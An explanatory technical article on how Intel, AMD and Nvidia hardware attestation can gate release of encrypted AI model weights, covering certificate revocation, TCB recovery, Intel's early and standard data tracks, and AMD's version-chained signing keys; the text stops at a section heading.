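# Revoking attestation keys and restoring trust after flaws in Intel, AMD and Nvidia secure hardware

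## What does hardware attestation prove to a developer who hands over an encrypted model?

In remote attestation, one computer gives another, over a network, signed evidence of what hardware, firmware and software it is running. A key tied to the chip signs the evidence, so the machine's owner cannot simply edit it. Intel and AMD build the feature into server processors, and Nvidia builds it into data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems.

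Attestation is useful to AI developers because a trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A developer who wants the model to run on a customer's own hardware can ship the weights encrypted and hold back the decryption key until attestation has proved what the customer's machine is. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which supplies the field's common vocabulary, lists this among its reference use cases and names the customer as a possible attacker. The protection depends on the attestation evidence being reliable. When a chip turns out to have a flaw or a signing key leaks, the vendor has to withdraw trust from hardware it has already sold.

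### The protected machine and the people around it

On an ordinary server, the operator can read and change all of a virtual machine's (VM's) memory through the hypervisor, the software that runs VMs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a machine that the operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A confidential VM is a whole VM inside a TEE; Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. According to Asad, McClurg and Woodhead's *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the processor in AMD's design encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects attempts by the host to swap pages or replay old ones. The host can still switch the VM off at any time, and neither Intel nor AMD claims to prevent this.

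A GPU needs its own protection because the host can tap the connection between it and the VM. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts traffic on that connection and blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory. Nvidia does not encrypt the GPU's memory because its threat model assumes that opening the chip package and probing inside is impractical.

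The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) says that the TCB of a TDX machine includes the processor, several modules that Intel signs, and all the software inside the VM. Intel publishes source code for its modules, but a customer still has to trust that the signed version matches the published one. Components that the vendor can update carry a security version number (SVN), which rises when the vendor releases a security fix. A machine's TCB level is the combination of these numbers.

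The chip produces the evidence. The host operator owns or rents out the machine and installs its firmware updates, and the design treats this operator as potentially hostile. The verifier, a piece of software or a service, checks the evidence against certificates, revocation data and a policy, and the developer's key server acts on the result. A developer can run the verifier and key server as one program or rely on somebody else's verifier, which it must then also trust. The vendor certifies the chip's key and publishes the values that genuine firmware should produce.

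The protection a developer gets also depends on who physically holds the server. Asad and colleagues state that SEV-SNP's threat model treats the company running the hypervisor as untrusted, but assumes that whoever holds the machine will not mount invasive attacks such as tapping the memory bus. Cheng and colleagues describe a broader threat model for TDX that includes attackers who probe buses. It excludes fault injection and power analysis, and TDX has no defence against an attacker who physically rolls memory back to an earlier state. A large cloud company would risk its reputation if its staff physically tampered with a customer's server, whereas a buyer running an encrypted model on its own server has a motive to tamper with it. Birkholz and colleagues make the general point that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its owner's premises and distrust an identical one in other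 hands.

### What an attestation report contains

An attestation report, which is about one kilobyte long on AMD hardware, contains a measurement of the software that the processor loaded into the VM at launch. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, which changes if even one byte of that software changes. The report also contains the version numbers of the platform's firmware, settings such as whether debug mode is on, and 64 bytes that the VM can fill with any data. In a typical AMD launch, the measurement covers the virtual firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial ramdisk and the kernel's command line. It does not cover programs that the VM loads from disk afterwards, unless the measured software checks them.

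The chip signs the report with its attestation key, a private key held by the chip or certified by a key held there. A verifier who has never seen the chip can check the signature through a chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Intel certifies a key for each platform, and that key certifies the one that signs reports. AMD's root key certifies a key for each processor family, which certifies each chip's key. Nvidia's chain has five certificates, from the GPU's attestation certificate up to Nvidia's root. In each case the verifier follows the signatures up to a root certificate it already has.

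The verifier should store its own copy of that root. If it fetched the root each time, an attacker on the network could substitute a false root with a complete, consistent certificate chain below it. Asad and colleagues give this advice for AMD. In the Nvidia procedure that Gu and colleagues traced, the verifier discards the root that the GPU driver supplies and uses a local copy.

A valid chain shows that the report came from genuine hardware at a stated firmware version, and that the VM started from a particular set of bytes. According to Asad and colleagues, attestation does not prove that the code is correct or secure, that nobody has broken into the VM since launch, or that nothing leaks through side channels such as timing. If someone has planted a backdoor in the VM image, the report will contain an accurate hash of the backdoored image. The developer therefore has to compute the expected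 measurement beforehand from software that it has reviewed, and to build that software reproducibly, since a different timestamp in one file changes the hash.

### Releasing the key, step by step

In this example, a developer ships encrypted weights to a customer's server, which has a CPU running a confidential VM and several Nvidia GPUs. (The hardware is assumed to be a generation on which Nvidia supports confidential mode across several GPUs. Nvidia had disabled that for its Hopper generation when Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025.) The developer runs a key server on its own premises, and the exchange goes roughly as follows.

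1. The customer starts the confidential VM from an image that the developer built. The processor measures the image as it loads. The weights lie on the server's disk, still encrypted.
2. A small program in the VM, the attestation agent, asks the key server for the decryption key. The key server replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, so that the customer cannot replay an old report.
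3. The agent generates a fresh pair of encryption keys and requests a report from the CPU, putting a hash of the nonce and its new public key into the 64-byte field. The platform signs the report.
4. Software in the VM examines each GPU. It retrieves the GPU's certificate chain, asks Nvidia's servers whether any certificate in it stands revoked, and obtains a signed report with 64 measurement records. It compares these with a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a file signed by Nvidia with the measurements that a genuine driver or firmware version should produce. If everything matches, the VM can put the GPU into its ready state.
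5. The agent sends the CPU's report and its public key to the key server.
6. The key server checks the certificate chain up to the vendor's root, the revocation status of each certificate, and the signature on the report. It then checks the contents: the measurement must match the developer's image, the firmware versions must meet the developer's minimum, debug mode must be off, and the 64-byte field must match the nonce and the public key.
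7. If every check passes, the key server encrypts the model's decryption key to the agent's public key and sends it. The agent decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted link.

The public key in step 3 ties the report to a secret that only the attested VM holds. Without it, a customer with one honest machine and one compromised machine could forward the key server's challenge to the honest machine and collect the decryption key on the compromised one. Cheng and colleagues call this a relay attack.

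The developer can choose between two designs for step 4. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the GPU verifier runs inside the confidential VM, so the key server never receives the GPUs' reports. The key server can still rely on the result if the CPU's measurement covers the verifier software, because the developer then knows which checks that software performs. Alternatively, the VM can forward each GPU's report to the key server, which checks it directly. Birkholz and colleagues allow both arrangements for what they call a composite device, in which one part collects evidence from the others and communicates with outside systems.

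The two arrangements handle revocation differently. If the VM checks the GPU itself, its queries to Nvidia go over a network that the customer controls and can block, so the developer has to write the software to treat a missing answer as a failure. If the VM forwards the reports to the developer's key server instead, the query goes over the developer's own network, but the key server has more work to do.

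### How an issuer takes back a certificate

A certificate can remain valid after the circumstances in which it was issued have changed. When an issuer revokes a certificate, it declares that the certificate, and therefore the key it certifies, must no longer be trusted. There are two common ways to publish a revocation.

The older method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out its standard format. CAcert's *Glossary* reproduces the standard's definition of a CRL as a time-stamped, signed and freely available list that identifies each revoked certificate by its serial number. The issuer periodically publishes a new list. A verifier downloads the list, checks its signature and searches it for the serial numbers of the certificates in the chain.

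With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a client asks about one certificate instead of checking a revocation list. *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) specifies that the client sends the certificate's identifier to a server, called the responder, and does not accept the certificate until it gets a reply. The reply is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Revoked" can mean a temporary hold or a permanent withdrawal. "Good" means only that no currently valid certificate with that serial number is revoked. It does not show that the issuer ever issued the certificate, and the client still has to check the certificate chain.

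The usual argument for OCSP is that it gives verifiers fresher information than a cached revocation list, which omits any revocation made after the download. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that host TDX machines, the revocation lists and version data that verifiers need currently expire 30 days after download. A verifier that fetched its copy the day before Intel revoked a certificate could keep accepting that certificate for another 29 days, until the copy expired. Verifiers are allowed to refresh sooner, and a developer protecting valuable weights should make sure theirs does.

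OCSP responders may also sign answers in advance, giving each a time by which newer information will be available. Plain OCSP scales badly when very many clients ask, so Ito, Wilson and colleagues wrote their own version of the protocol in *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*. A verifier that wants an answer made for its own request can include a nonce, an optional extension that Sharma (2024) updated in *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension*. Implementers must also decide what a verifier does when no answer arrives. OCSP error messages are unsigned, so if a verifier treats an error as permission to proceed, anyone on the network path can forge one and bypass the revocation check.

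CRLs protect privacy better than OCSP, because an OCSP request names the certificate being checked, while downloading a CRL reveals only an interest in that list. Where every chip has its own certificate, the OCSP responder learns which device somebody is checking, when, and from what network address. For the developer in the example, those requests could form a record of which customers run its model and how often their machines restart. CRLs do not remove the problem entirely, because the verifier must also obtain the chip's own certificate, and AMD's download service takes the chip's identifier as part of the request. A verifier that stores the certificate needs to ask only once for each firmware version.

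Revocation lists also work better offline. A customer with an isolated network can bring in a signed list on a disk, and the verifier can check it without contacting anyone. Intel documents a comparable method for registering machines that have no internet connection. Live OCSP needs a connection to the responder. In the example, the key server is online at the developer's premises, so it can use either method. If the customer required full isolation, the developer would have to put a key server inside the customer's network, and its revocation data would be only as recent as the last disk.

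### Firmware flaws, leaked keys and broken roots

Both methods act on certificates, and a certificate is not always what has gone wrong.

The most common failure is a flaw in firmware that the vendor can update. In a process called TCB recovery, the vendor fixes the component and raises its version number, the host operator installs the fix, and remote parties check that the machine has it. Intel's guide says that the operator usually has to update the affected software and reboot, and in some cases register the machine with Intel again. Intel aims to carry out TCB recovery twice a year. The chip's identity remains sound, so there is no need to revoke it. The developer does need to raise the minimum version in the key server's policy, because otherwise a customer could keep the old firmware and still pass verification. Version numbers can also be too coarse, since a machine may run new firmware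 with a particular protection switched off. Asad and colleagues point out that newer AMD reports state separately which mitigations are active.

Anyone who has one device's private attestation key can sign a report describing a correctly configured confidential VM while running an ordinary, unprotected machine. If the key belongs to an up-to-date device, the minimum-version rule doesn't catch forged reports. The right remedy is to revoke that device's certificate, which leaves every other machine working. But the vendor first has to find out about the leak. A forged report looks the same as a genuine one, and a customer who extracted the key from its own server to steal a model has no reason to tell anyone.

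Trust is hardest to restore when the flaw is in hardware that no update can change, or when a root secret from which a device's other keys derive has leaked. AMD's design makes each signing key depend on both the chip's fused secret and its firmware version, so a key stolen under old firmware should be useless under new firmware. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the root seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors and could forge reports at any firmware version. TCB recovery fails against this because the forger can claim whatever version the verifier requires. Revoking individual devices would work for chips that AMD knew to be compromised, but someone could have extracted the seed from any vulnerable chip without leaving a trace. Revoking the whole generation would cover every compromised chip but also cut off every honest owner. Similarly, if an issuer's own private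 key leaks, an OCSP responder may answer "revoked" for every certificate that the issuer ever signed.

These failures overlap. The seed extraction relied on a chain of firmware vulnerabilities, and AMD patched the one that made it possible. The patch makes further extractions harder, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a seed they already have.

### The vendor revokes hardware, never a model

The vendor either controls these remedies or signs the data they depend on, and all of them concern chips and firmware. Intel, AMD and Nvidia can revoke certificates and raise version numbers. Their revocation lists have no entries for customers, model weights or decryption keys, and the vendors need not know that the model exists. When a vendor revokes a device's certificate, the device should fail its next attestation, but a customer's VM that is already running is unaffected. It has the decrypted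 weights in memory and can keep serving the model until it next needs something from the key server.

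## How does Intel restore trust in its processors after a flaw?

Most flaws Intel discloses in its TEEs are in code it can replace, so it usually responds with TCB recovery. For a year after each disclosure, however, Intel continues to serve older version data by default, so the same machine can pass one developer's check and fail another's on the same day.

### From the platform's key to a signed quote

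Besides TDX, Intel sells Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that protects an enclave, a small part of one program. Intel designed its attestation system for SGX and later extended it to TDX, so a host must have SGX switched on before it can attest a TDX VM. Intel calls a signed attestation report a quote. According to Intel, a host produces a quote for a confidential VM as follows.

1. The VM asks the processor for a report on itself. Hardware instructions carry out every security-critical part of this step.
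2. The VM hands the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in SGX on the same host. The quoting enclave checks that the report came from that host.
3. The quoting enclave signs the report with its attestation key. The signed report is the quote, and the VM sends it to the developer's key server.

An SGX enclave gets its quote in much the same way, from a quoting enclave for SGX.

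The verifier also needs evidence that a real quoting enclave made the signature. Another Intel enclave on the host provides this by signing the quoting enclave's attestation key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel certifies the PCK, and the certificates lead up to the Intel SGX Root CA. Beekman (2025) points out in *Act now* that TDX also depends on this root, despite the root's name, as do Intel's lists of secure and insecure versions.

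Intel defines the PCK as unique to the platform and to its TCB. When the platform's firmware versions change, the key changes too, and Intel issues a separate certificate for each version level. Each certificate lists the security version numbers of the components it covers. An operator who keeps old firmware cannot use the certificate for the new version, because the old firmware cannot produce the matching private key. The version number of the TDX module, the Intel software that runs confidential VMs, instead goes into the report itself. Intel does not require operators to register a machine again when only the module has changed.

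Registration gives Intel what it needs to compute the certificates. When a machine first boots, it prepares a file containing the keys its processors share, encrypted for Intel's registration service. If the operator registers directly, Intel stores this file and can issue later certificates when the operator sends only the platform's permanent identifier. The developer therefore trusts Intel to guard those keys as well as to write sound firmware.

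Early SGX releases used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a scheme in which Intel ran the only service that could verify quotes and the machines sending them were anonymous.

### One recovery, from the fix to the new verdict

Intel's most recent recovery with published dates, number 21, began on 10 February 2026. It covers only TDX, according to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a page with a table of affected processors and the action each one needs.

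1. **Fix.** Intel corrects the component and publishes an advisory. In this case Intel (2026) disclosed flaws in the TDX module that could leak information or give an attacker extra privileges, some of which Google had found in a review of TDX. For 5th-generation Xeon processors, the corrected release is module 1.5.24.
2. **New version numbers.** Intel raises the component's security version number, which is separate from a release number such as 1.5.24. Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice on Intel's forum, explains that for microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, this number also prevents rollback: the processor will not load an update whose number is lower than the current one.
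3. **Signed TCB information.** For each processor type, Intel signs a file listing combinations of version numbers and the status that each combination now deserves. The file also carries an evaluation number, which rises with every recovery.
4. **New PCK certificates.** Intel issues certificates for the new version level. The host operator downloads them into a local cache, because Intel's terms of use forbid production systems from fetching this data on the fly.
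5. **Host update.** The operator installs the fix and restarts the machine if necessary. If the fix changed something in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, the operator must also register the machine again.
6. **New verdict.** The verifier downloads the new TCB information and compares it with the version numbers in the quote and the PCK certificate. A machine without the fix is now out of date.

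Steps 3 and 4 can go wrong at Intel's end. After recovery 19 began in May 2025, Intel's early data for some older server processors required a new BIOS, although a fix loaded by the operating system should have been enough. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel attributed this to an implementation oversight and scheduled a correction for 8 August. For almost three months, operators who had applied the necessary fix could not get the best verdict from that data. After the correction, they still had to fetch new PCK certificates, and anyone who had cached the old data had to refresh it.

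Hosts can also fail attestation after a recovery for local reasons. Intel's 2023 support article *Encountered Error* describes a machine that remained out of date after the operator had applied the recovery procedure. Intel's remedy was to install the manufacturer's newest BIOS and reset the machine's SGX state. After such a reset, the machine must be registered again.

### The statuses a verifier can return

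Intel defines six statuses in the documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service. Intel's signed data and verification software also allow a seventh, Revoked.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the latest firmware and software, and no known advisory applies. |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform has the latest patches, but the software inside the enclave or VM must supply a mitigation of its own. |
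| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform has the latest patches, but a hardware setting leaves a known weakness open. |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the previous conditions apply. |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a fix that the recovery requires. |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks a required fix and also needs a change of settings. |
| Revoked | Intel has withdrawn trust from the platform's key or from its version level. |

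A platform's status stays Revoked even after another patch if Intel has put its PCK certificate on a revocation list. Intel did this in November 2025 after researchers published a tool that used a genuine attestation key to fake quotes. An OutOfDate status is less serious, and an honest operator can clear it by updating.

Interpreting the three statuses between UpToDate and OutOfDate takes some judgement. Intel explains for SGX that two patched machines with different settings may not be equally secure, so a fully patched host may never reach UpToDate. Under several advisories, for instance, any machine with hyper-threading (which lets one processor core run two tasks at once) turned on gets the status ConfigurationNeeded. A key server that accepts only UpToDate would reject such a machine until the machine's operator changed the setting.

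A patched platform gets the status SWHardeningNeeded whether or not the software in an enclave includes the mitigation, because Intel's data cannot show this. In the running example, the developer built the VM image and checks its measurement, so it can safely accept the status once it has confirmed that the mitigation is there. With ConfigurationNeeded, the customer controls the setting, and the developer has to decide whether the weakness matters against an attacker who owns the machine.

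A verifier can also return the identifiers of the advisories behind a verdict, but these have been less reliable than the status. Intel's quote verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module from its list, a fault that first appeared with recovery 18 and persisted into recovery 20. According to Intel, the status and date were still accurate, and a library release in late 2025 fixed the list. In August 2026 Intel (2026) disclosed another flaw that could make the library return too little detail for a customer to judge a platform's security. A policy that rejected machines only when a particular advisory appeared could therefore have missed some affected machines, so the library needs updates as well as the host.

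Old processors eventually lose their good status even without a new flaw. Intel sets an end-of-servicing date for each product, after which it no longer assesses the product for vulnerabilities. Intel marks these processors in the first recovery after that date, and they can no longer obtain UpToDate or any similar result. In an intermediate stage, general updates stop, but Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee.

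### Why some fixes need a restart

Some fixes take effect while the machine is running. Others need a warm reset, which restarts the machine without cutting the power, or a new BIOS and a cold reset, which cuts the power. The required action depends mostly on when the machine loads the faulty component and when attestation picks up its new version number. Intel gives each processor a code for the action it needs.

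The TDX module is the easiest part to update because the hypervisor loads it. If the hypervisor supports TDPRESERVING, the operator can replace the module on a running machine, and later quotes will reflect the new version. Otherwise, the operator needs a warm reset, after which the hypervisor loads the new module. Recovery 21 requires only a module update on 5th-generation Xeon hosts.

The operating system can load some microcode updates at runtime. For SGX, the operator must then shut down every enclave, run the EUPDATESVN instruction to refresh the version number, and start the enclaves again. If the operating system doesn't support EUPDATESVN, a warm reset also works, as long as the system loads the microcode before the first enclave starts. Other updates appear in attestation only if the machine loads the microcode from the flash chip that stores the BIOS, so the operator needs a new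 BIOS from the server's manufacturer.

The most disruptive fixes involve authenticated code modules, small programs signed by Intel, some of which run while the machine starts. When these modules are part of the BIOS, the operator needs a BIOS update and a cold reset. Recovery 18, in late 2024, required this for 5th-generation Xeon hosts. Recovery 19 required it for Xeon 6 processors with E-cores, the only TDX product that recovery covered.

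A fix can also start working before attestation reflects it. One class of code module can be replaced at runtime, which protects the machine at once but destroys every VM on the host. The operator still needs a cold reset to complete the recovery, and until then attestation doesn't show the fix. A developer who sees OutOfDate therefore can't tell a customer who has ignored the fix from one who has installed it and is waiting for a maintenance window to reset the machine.

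Intel also has a code for flaws that it does not plan to mitigate, but no processor in its June 2026 table had that code. TCB recovery would not help with such a flaw, because there would be no fixed version to require.

### Early and standard data

Intel serves its TCB information on two tracks. On the day of public disclosure, a verifier can get the new data by adding the parameter "update=early" to its request. A request without the parameter uses the "standard" track, which gets the same data 12 months later.

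The dates come from Intel, along with what each recovery requires of a 5th-generation Xeon host.

| Recovery | Early track | Standard track | Needed on a 5th-generation Xeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 | Nothing new |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | TDX module 1.5.16 and a BIOS with new microcode |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 | TDX module 1.5.24 |

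These three recoveries began within nine months of one another, faster than the two a year that Intel aims for. Because new recoveries begin before earlier ones become standard, there can be a recovery in between whose data neither track serves. On 1 July 2026, for example, the standard track served recovery 19 and the early track served recovery 21. Machines that met recovery 20 would have been out of date on the early track, and the standard track would not have distinguished them from machines that met only recovery 19. Intel therefore lets verifiers request a recovery by its evaluation number, and provides a signed list of recent numbers that shows a verifier whether its data is the newest. Scott_R_Intel describes this case as one of the reasons for the change.

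More fixes have followed recovery 21. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed further flaws in the TDX module, the worst of which it rated high in severity. They affect release 1.5.28 and earlier on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors, including the 1.5.24 release that satisfies recovery 21. On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in Xeon 6 processors and said it was planning a TCB recovery to address it, but gave no number or date. Intel announced no recovery in its TDX module advisory. A verifier cannot enforce either fix through Intel's status until Intel publishes data that requires it.

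### One host on both tracks

Suppose the customer's server in the running example has 5th-generation Xeon processors and the date is 1 October 2026. In the autumn of 2025 the customer installed TDX module 1.5.16 and the BIOS that recovery 20 requires, and has changed nothing since. None of the machine's settings raises a warning. Two developers each ask the server for a quote.

The first developer's verifier requests Intel's data without a parameter and receives the standard track, which has served recovery 20 since 12 August. The server meets every requirement of that recovery, so the verdict is UpToDate. The second developer's verifier requests early data, which dates from recovery 21 or later and requires at least module 1.5.24, so the verdict is OutOfDate. If both key servers accept only UpToDate, the first releases the model's decryption key to a machine whose flaws Intel disclosed almost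 eight months earlier, and the second withholds it.

The first developer could find out by checking the evaluation number. Its data has the number 20, and Intel's list of recent numbers goes to at least 21. If the developer checks only the status, it will see a clean result.

The outcome changes with the version and the date:

- With a module too old for recovery 20, the server fails on both tracks on 1 October. On 11 August it would still have passed on the standard track if it had the 2024 fixes, because recovery 19 asked nothing new of these processors. (Intel's table gives 1.5.16 as the required release, but Intel names 1.5.13 as the fixed release in one of the underlying advisories, so the verdict on releases between the two is uncertain.)
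- With module 1.5.24, the server passes on the standard track, and also on the early track for as long as recovery 21 is the newest. It remains exposed to the flaws that Intel disclosed in August 2026.
- If the customer leaves 1.5.16 in place until 10 February 2027, the standard track changes to recovery 21 and the server fails there too. A verifier still using a cached copy could accept it for up to about 30 days more, which would bring the total exposure after disclosure to around 13 months.

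### Why Intel allows the delay, and what it costs

Intel allows the grace period to keep services running. It argues that if every unpatched machine became out of date on disclosure day, a service that relies on attestation could end up refusing a large percentage of its users. Cloud companies need time to patch whole fleets, and Intel adds that their customers may also have to update their own software. Intel says statuses other than UpToDate are fairly common just after a recovery.

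The argument was stronger under EPID, when the machines were anonymous and often outside the service provider's control. Intel's verification service had to apply one grace period to everyone, although some software vendors wanted a longer one and others wanted none. Verifiers now run their own checks and can choose their own policies, and Intel supplies data for both strict and lenient ones. The length of the default grace period is harder to defend. Beekman, who works for the security company Fortanix, reports that valid versions of Intel's data used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel extended the gap to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months for the November 2024 recovery.

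The longer gap created a risk that had been small before. Several editions of the TCB information were valid at the same time, all traceable to Intel's root, and a verifier relying on that root alone could not tell which was newer. An infrastructure provider could supply an older edition and delay its security updates for a year without the customer knowing. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing the signed list of evaluation numbers. Beekman urges anyone who runs a verifier to check that the evaluation number in its data is recent enough, and anyone who buys verification to ask whether the seller does so. His article also advertises Fortanix's products in this field, but Intel's own dates confirm the 12-month gap.

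A developer who hands over model weights faces more risk than an ordinary cloud customer. A cloud company that patches late is usually just slow, but the customer in the example might want to steal the model. That customer can read Intel's advisory on the day of disclosure and keep running the old module while it looks for a way to exploit the flaw. Intel says that attacks on the August 2026 flaws are highly complex and require a privileged user. The customer already meets the second condition because it administers the machine.

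A developer in this position should use the early track and set its own, shorter grace period if its customers need one. Intel documents several ways to do this. One sample policy for Trust Authority accepts an out-of-date machine until seven months after the publication date of its version level. Under that rule, the server with module 1.5.16, whose level dates from August 2025, would have stopped passing in March 2026, about a month after the February disclosure. The seven months run from the older recovery, so the time an operator has after a disclosure depends on how long ago that recovery was. A developer who wants to give every customer, say, 45 days from disclosure has to write a rule that counts from the disclosure date.

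According to Intel, developers who run its verification library themselves have two further options. They can download the version data just before a recovery begins and keep it cached until it expires, which gives every workload that uses the cache the same grace period of up to about 30 days. Or they can read the date and evaluation number that the library returns with each verdict and set a different limit for each customer or enclave. The library also processes expired data and reports that it has expired, so the caller can decide whether to accept the result.

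Ignoring the expiry warning is dangerous because the practice has no set end, and because the warning covers revocation lists as well as version lists. A developer may have good reason to give a customer a month to install firmware, but a customer whose platform key has leaked should get no grace period. The two kinds of data need separate schedules, so that the verifier can keep using cached version information while still fetching new revocation lists.

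## How does AMD tie a chip's signing key to its firmware version?

An AMD chip's signing key depends on its firmware version and a secret fused into the chip, so a verifier can trust the version number in a report as long as that secret hasn't leaked. AMD leaves each verifier to decide which versions are new enough. Its specifications suggest that it cannot revoke the key of a single chip, only the intermediate key for a whole product line.

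### From AMD's root to the chip

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a chain of three keys. The AMD Root Key (ARK) signs a certificate for the AMD SEV Key (ASK). The ASK signs a certificate for the VCEK, and the VCEK signs attestation reports. Milan, Genoa and Turin, the third, fourth and fifth generations of AMD's EPYC server processors, each have their own ARK and ASK, with certificates that last 25 years. The Siena line uses Genoa's keys.

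A verifier gets the VCEK certificate from AMD's key distribution service, a public web server. The request contains the product name, the chip's identifier and a version number for each firmware component. AMD creates the certificate on request and does not store it. The certificate repeats the identifier and version numbers, and the verifier must check that they match those in the attestation report.

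AMD can do this without contacting the chip, so it must hold each chip's secret or something from which it can compute the same keys. Developers therefore rely on AMD to guard those secrets, much as they rely on Intel to guard the keys that Intel machines register.

Customers can request a certificate for a version that AMD has not yet released, so that it is ready before they update. According to the same specification, the service returns an error if a number exceeds the latest one for its component. These statements are consistent if the service has the new number before AMD releases the firmware. The service treats any version number missing from a request as zero. A valid certificate shows which key belongs to a chip at a given version, but not whether that version is safe.

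### Why AMD gave up the earlier key

The first two EPYC generations supported SEV and SEV-ES, older forms of AMD's protection, and signed with a fixed Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The firmware simply reported its own version number. According to AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020), a VM's owner could set a minimum version, but no cryptography backed the check.

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert describe obtaining the private CEKs of three EPYC processors and using them to make signatures that verified against AMD's certificates. AMD could not fix this with an update, because the CEK was the same under every firmware version, so a stolen copy kept working. The researchers planned to withhold the exact details until customers could buy fixed hardware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues call the CEK static and non-revocable.

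With SEV-SNP, AMD made the signing key depend on the firmware version. SNP-capable processors still keep the old CEK to run older kinds of confidential VM, so the developer's key server should accept only SEV-SNP reports.

### The one-way chain

The derivation uses a hash function, which is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how it works on Milan. The chip treats its root seed as the value for version 255, the highest possible. It hashes the seed once to get the value for version 254, hashes that to get the value for version 253, and continues down to the version of the firmware it is about to start. Older firmware therefore gets a value that has been hashed more times.

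A toy example with five firmware versions, 0 to 4, shows why this works in only one direction. Instead of using a real hash function, the toy chip squares a number, divides by 989 and keeps the remainder. The root seed is 123.

| Firmware version | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The root seed itself | 123 |
| 3 | 123² = 15,129, which leaves a remainder of 294 | 294 |
| 2 | 294² = 86,436, which leaves a remainder of 393 | 393 |
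| 1 | 393² = 154,449, which leaves a remainder of 165 | 165 |
| 0 | 165² = 27,225, which leaves a remainder of 522 | 522 |

Suppose the machine runs version 2. The chip's permanent boot code starts from 123, does two rounds to reach 393, locks away the root seed and erases the value in between. The version 2 firmware can do further rounds to get 165 and 522. To get the value for version 3, it would have to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 393 when divided by 989. A computer could find one by trying every number up to 989, but a real seed is 256 bits long, which is too many possibilities to try.

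Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in version 2 and copies the value 393. The attacker can then sign reports as version 2, 1 or 0. AMD fixes the flaw in version 3, and a patched machine derives 294, which the attacker has never seen. The stolen value becomes useless once the developer raises its minimum version to 3. Until then, the attacker can keep signing reports that the developer accepts, even after the machine is patched.

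AMD lets the firmware compute the VCEK for any version up to its current one so that secrets can move from an older version to a newer one, according to its *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025). For example, a VM that encrypted its data with a key tied to version 2 can still read the data after an update.

Asad and colleagues write that an attacker can't use the key for one version to compute the key for any other. That appears to be true of the finished signing key, because the chip applies a separate hash to a chain value before using it outside the chain. But an attacker who has a value from the chain can compute all the older ones. Developers who learn of a leak rarely know whether the attacker took a signing key or a chain value, so they should distrust every version up to and including the flawed one.

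AMD's firmware has several components, each with its own version number. In Shen and Qin's account of Milan, the permanent boot code starts a bootloader, followed by the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, and the result of one component's chain is the starting point for the next. An attacker who controls the bootloader therefore has the starting point of the SEV firmware's chain, and can compute keys for any version of the SEV firmware or microcode that goes with that bootloader. Raising the minimum microcode version wouldn't help against a broken bootloader, so the developer has to raise the minimum version of the component that had the flaw.

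All of this assumes that the root seed stays inside the chip, which on Milan it has not always done.

### The cloud provider's key

A VCEK identifies the chip that signed with it, and some cloud providers don't want their customers to know which physical machine they are using. AMD offers these providers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD keeps a secret seed for each enrolled provider and product line. When a provider makes a request for a particular machine, AMD uses the seed to derive a value for that machine's firmware version and encrypts it so that only that machine's chip can open it. The provider then loads the value into the machine, whose firmware can sign with the VLEK in place of the VCEK. The provider can also stop its VMs from using the VCEK.

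AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a chain that starts from the same ARK but uses a different intermediate key, the AMD SEV-VLEK Key (ASVK). The VLEK certificate includes the provider and the firmware versions but has no field for the chip.

A leaked VLEK is harder to recover from than a leaked VCEK, although Asad and colleagues consider the two keys equivalent except that a VCEK identifies the chip. A VLEK is unique to a provider and a set of firmware versions, so all of that provider's machines in one product line share it when they run the same firmware. If someone stole it from one machine, a verifier could not reject that machine's reports without rejecting all the others. The thief would also have some freedom in choosing the chip identifier in a forged report, because the certificate has no identifier to check it against.

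In the running example, the customer owns the server and is not an enrolled cloud provider, so the developer's key server should expect a VCEK and can refuse anything signed with a VLEK.

### Checking for one particular fix

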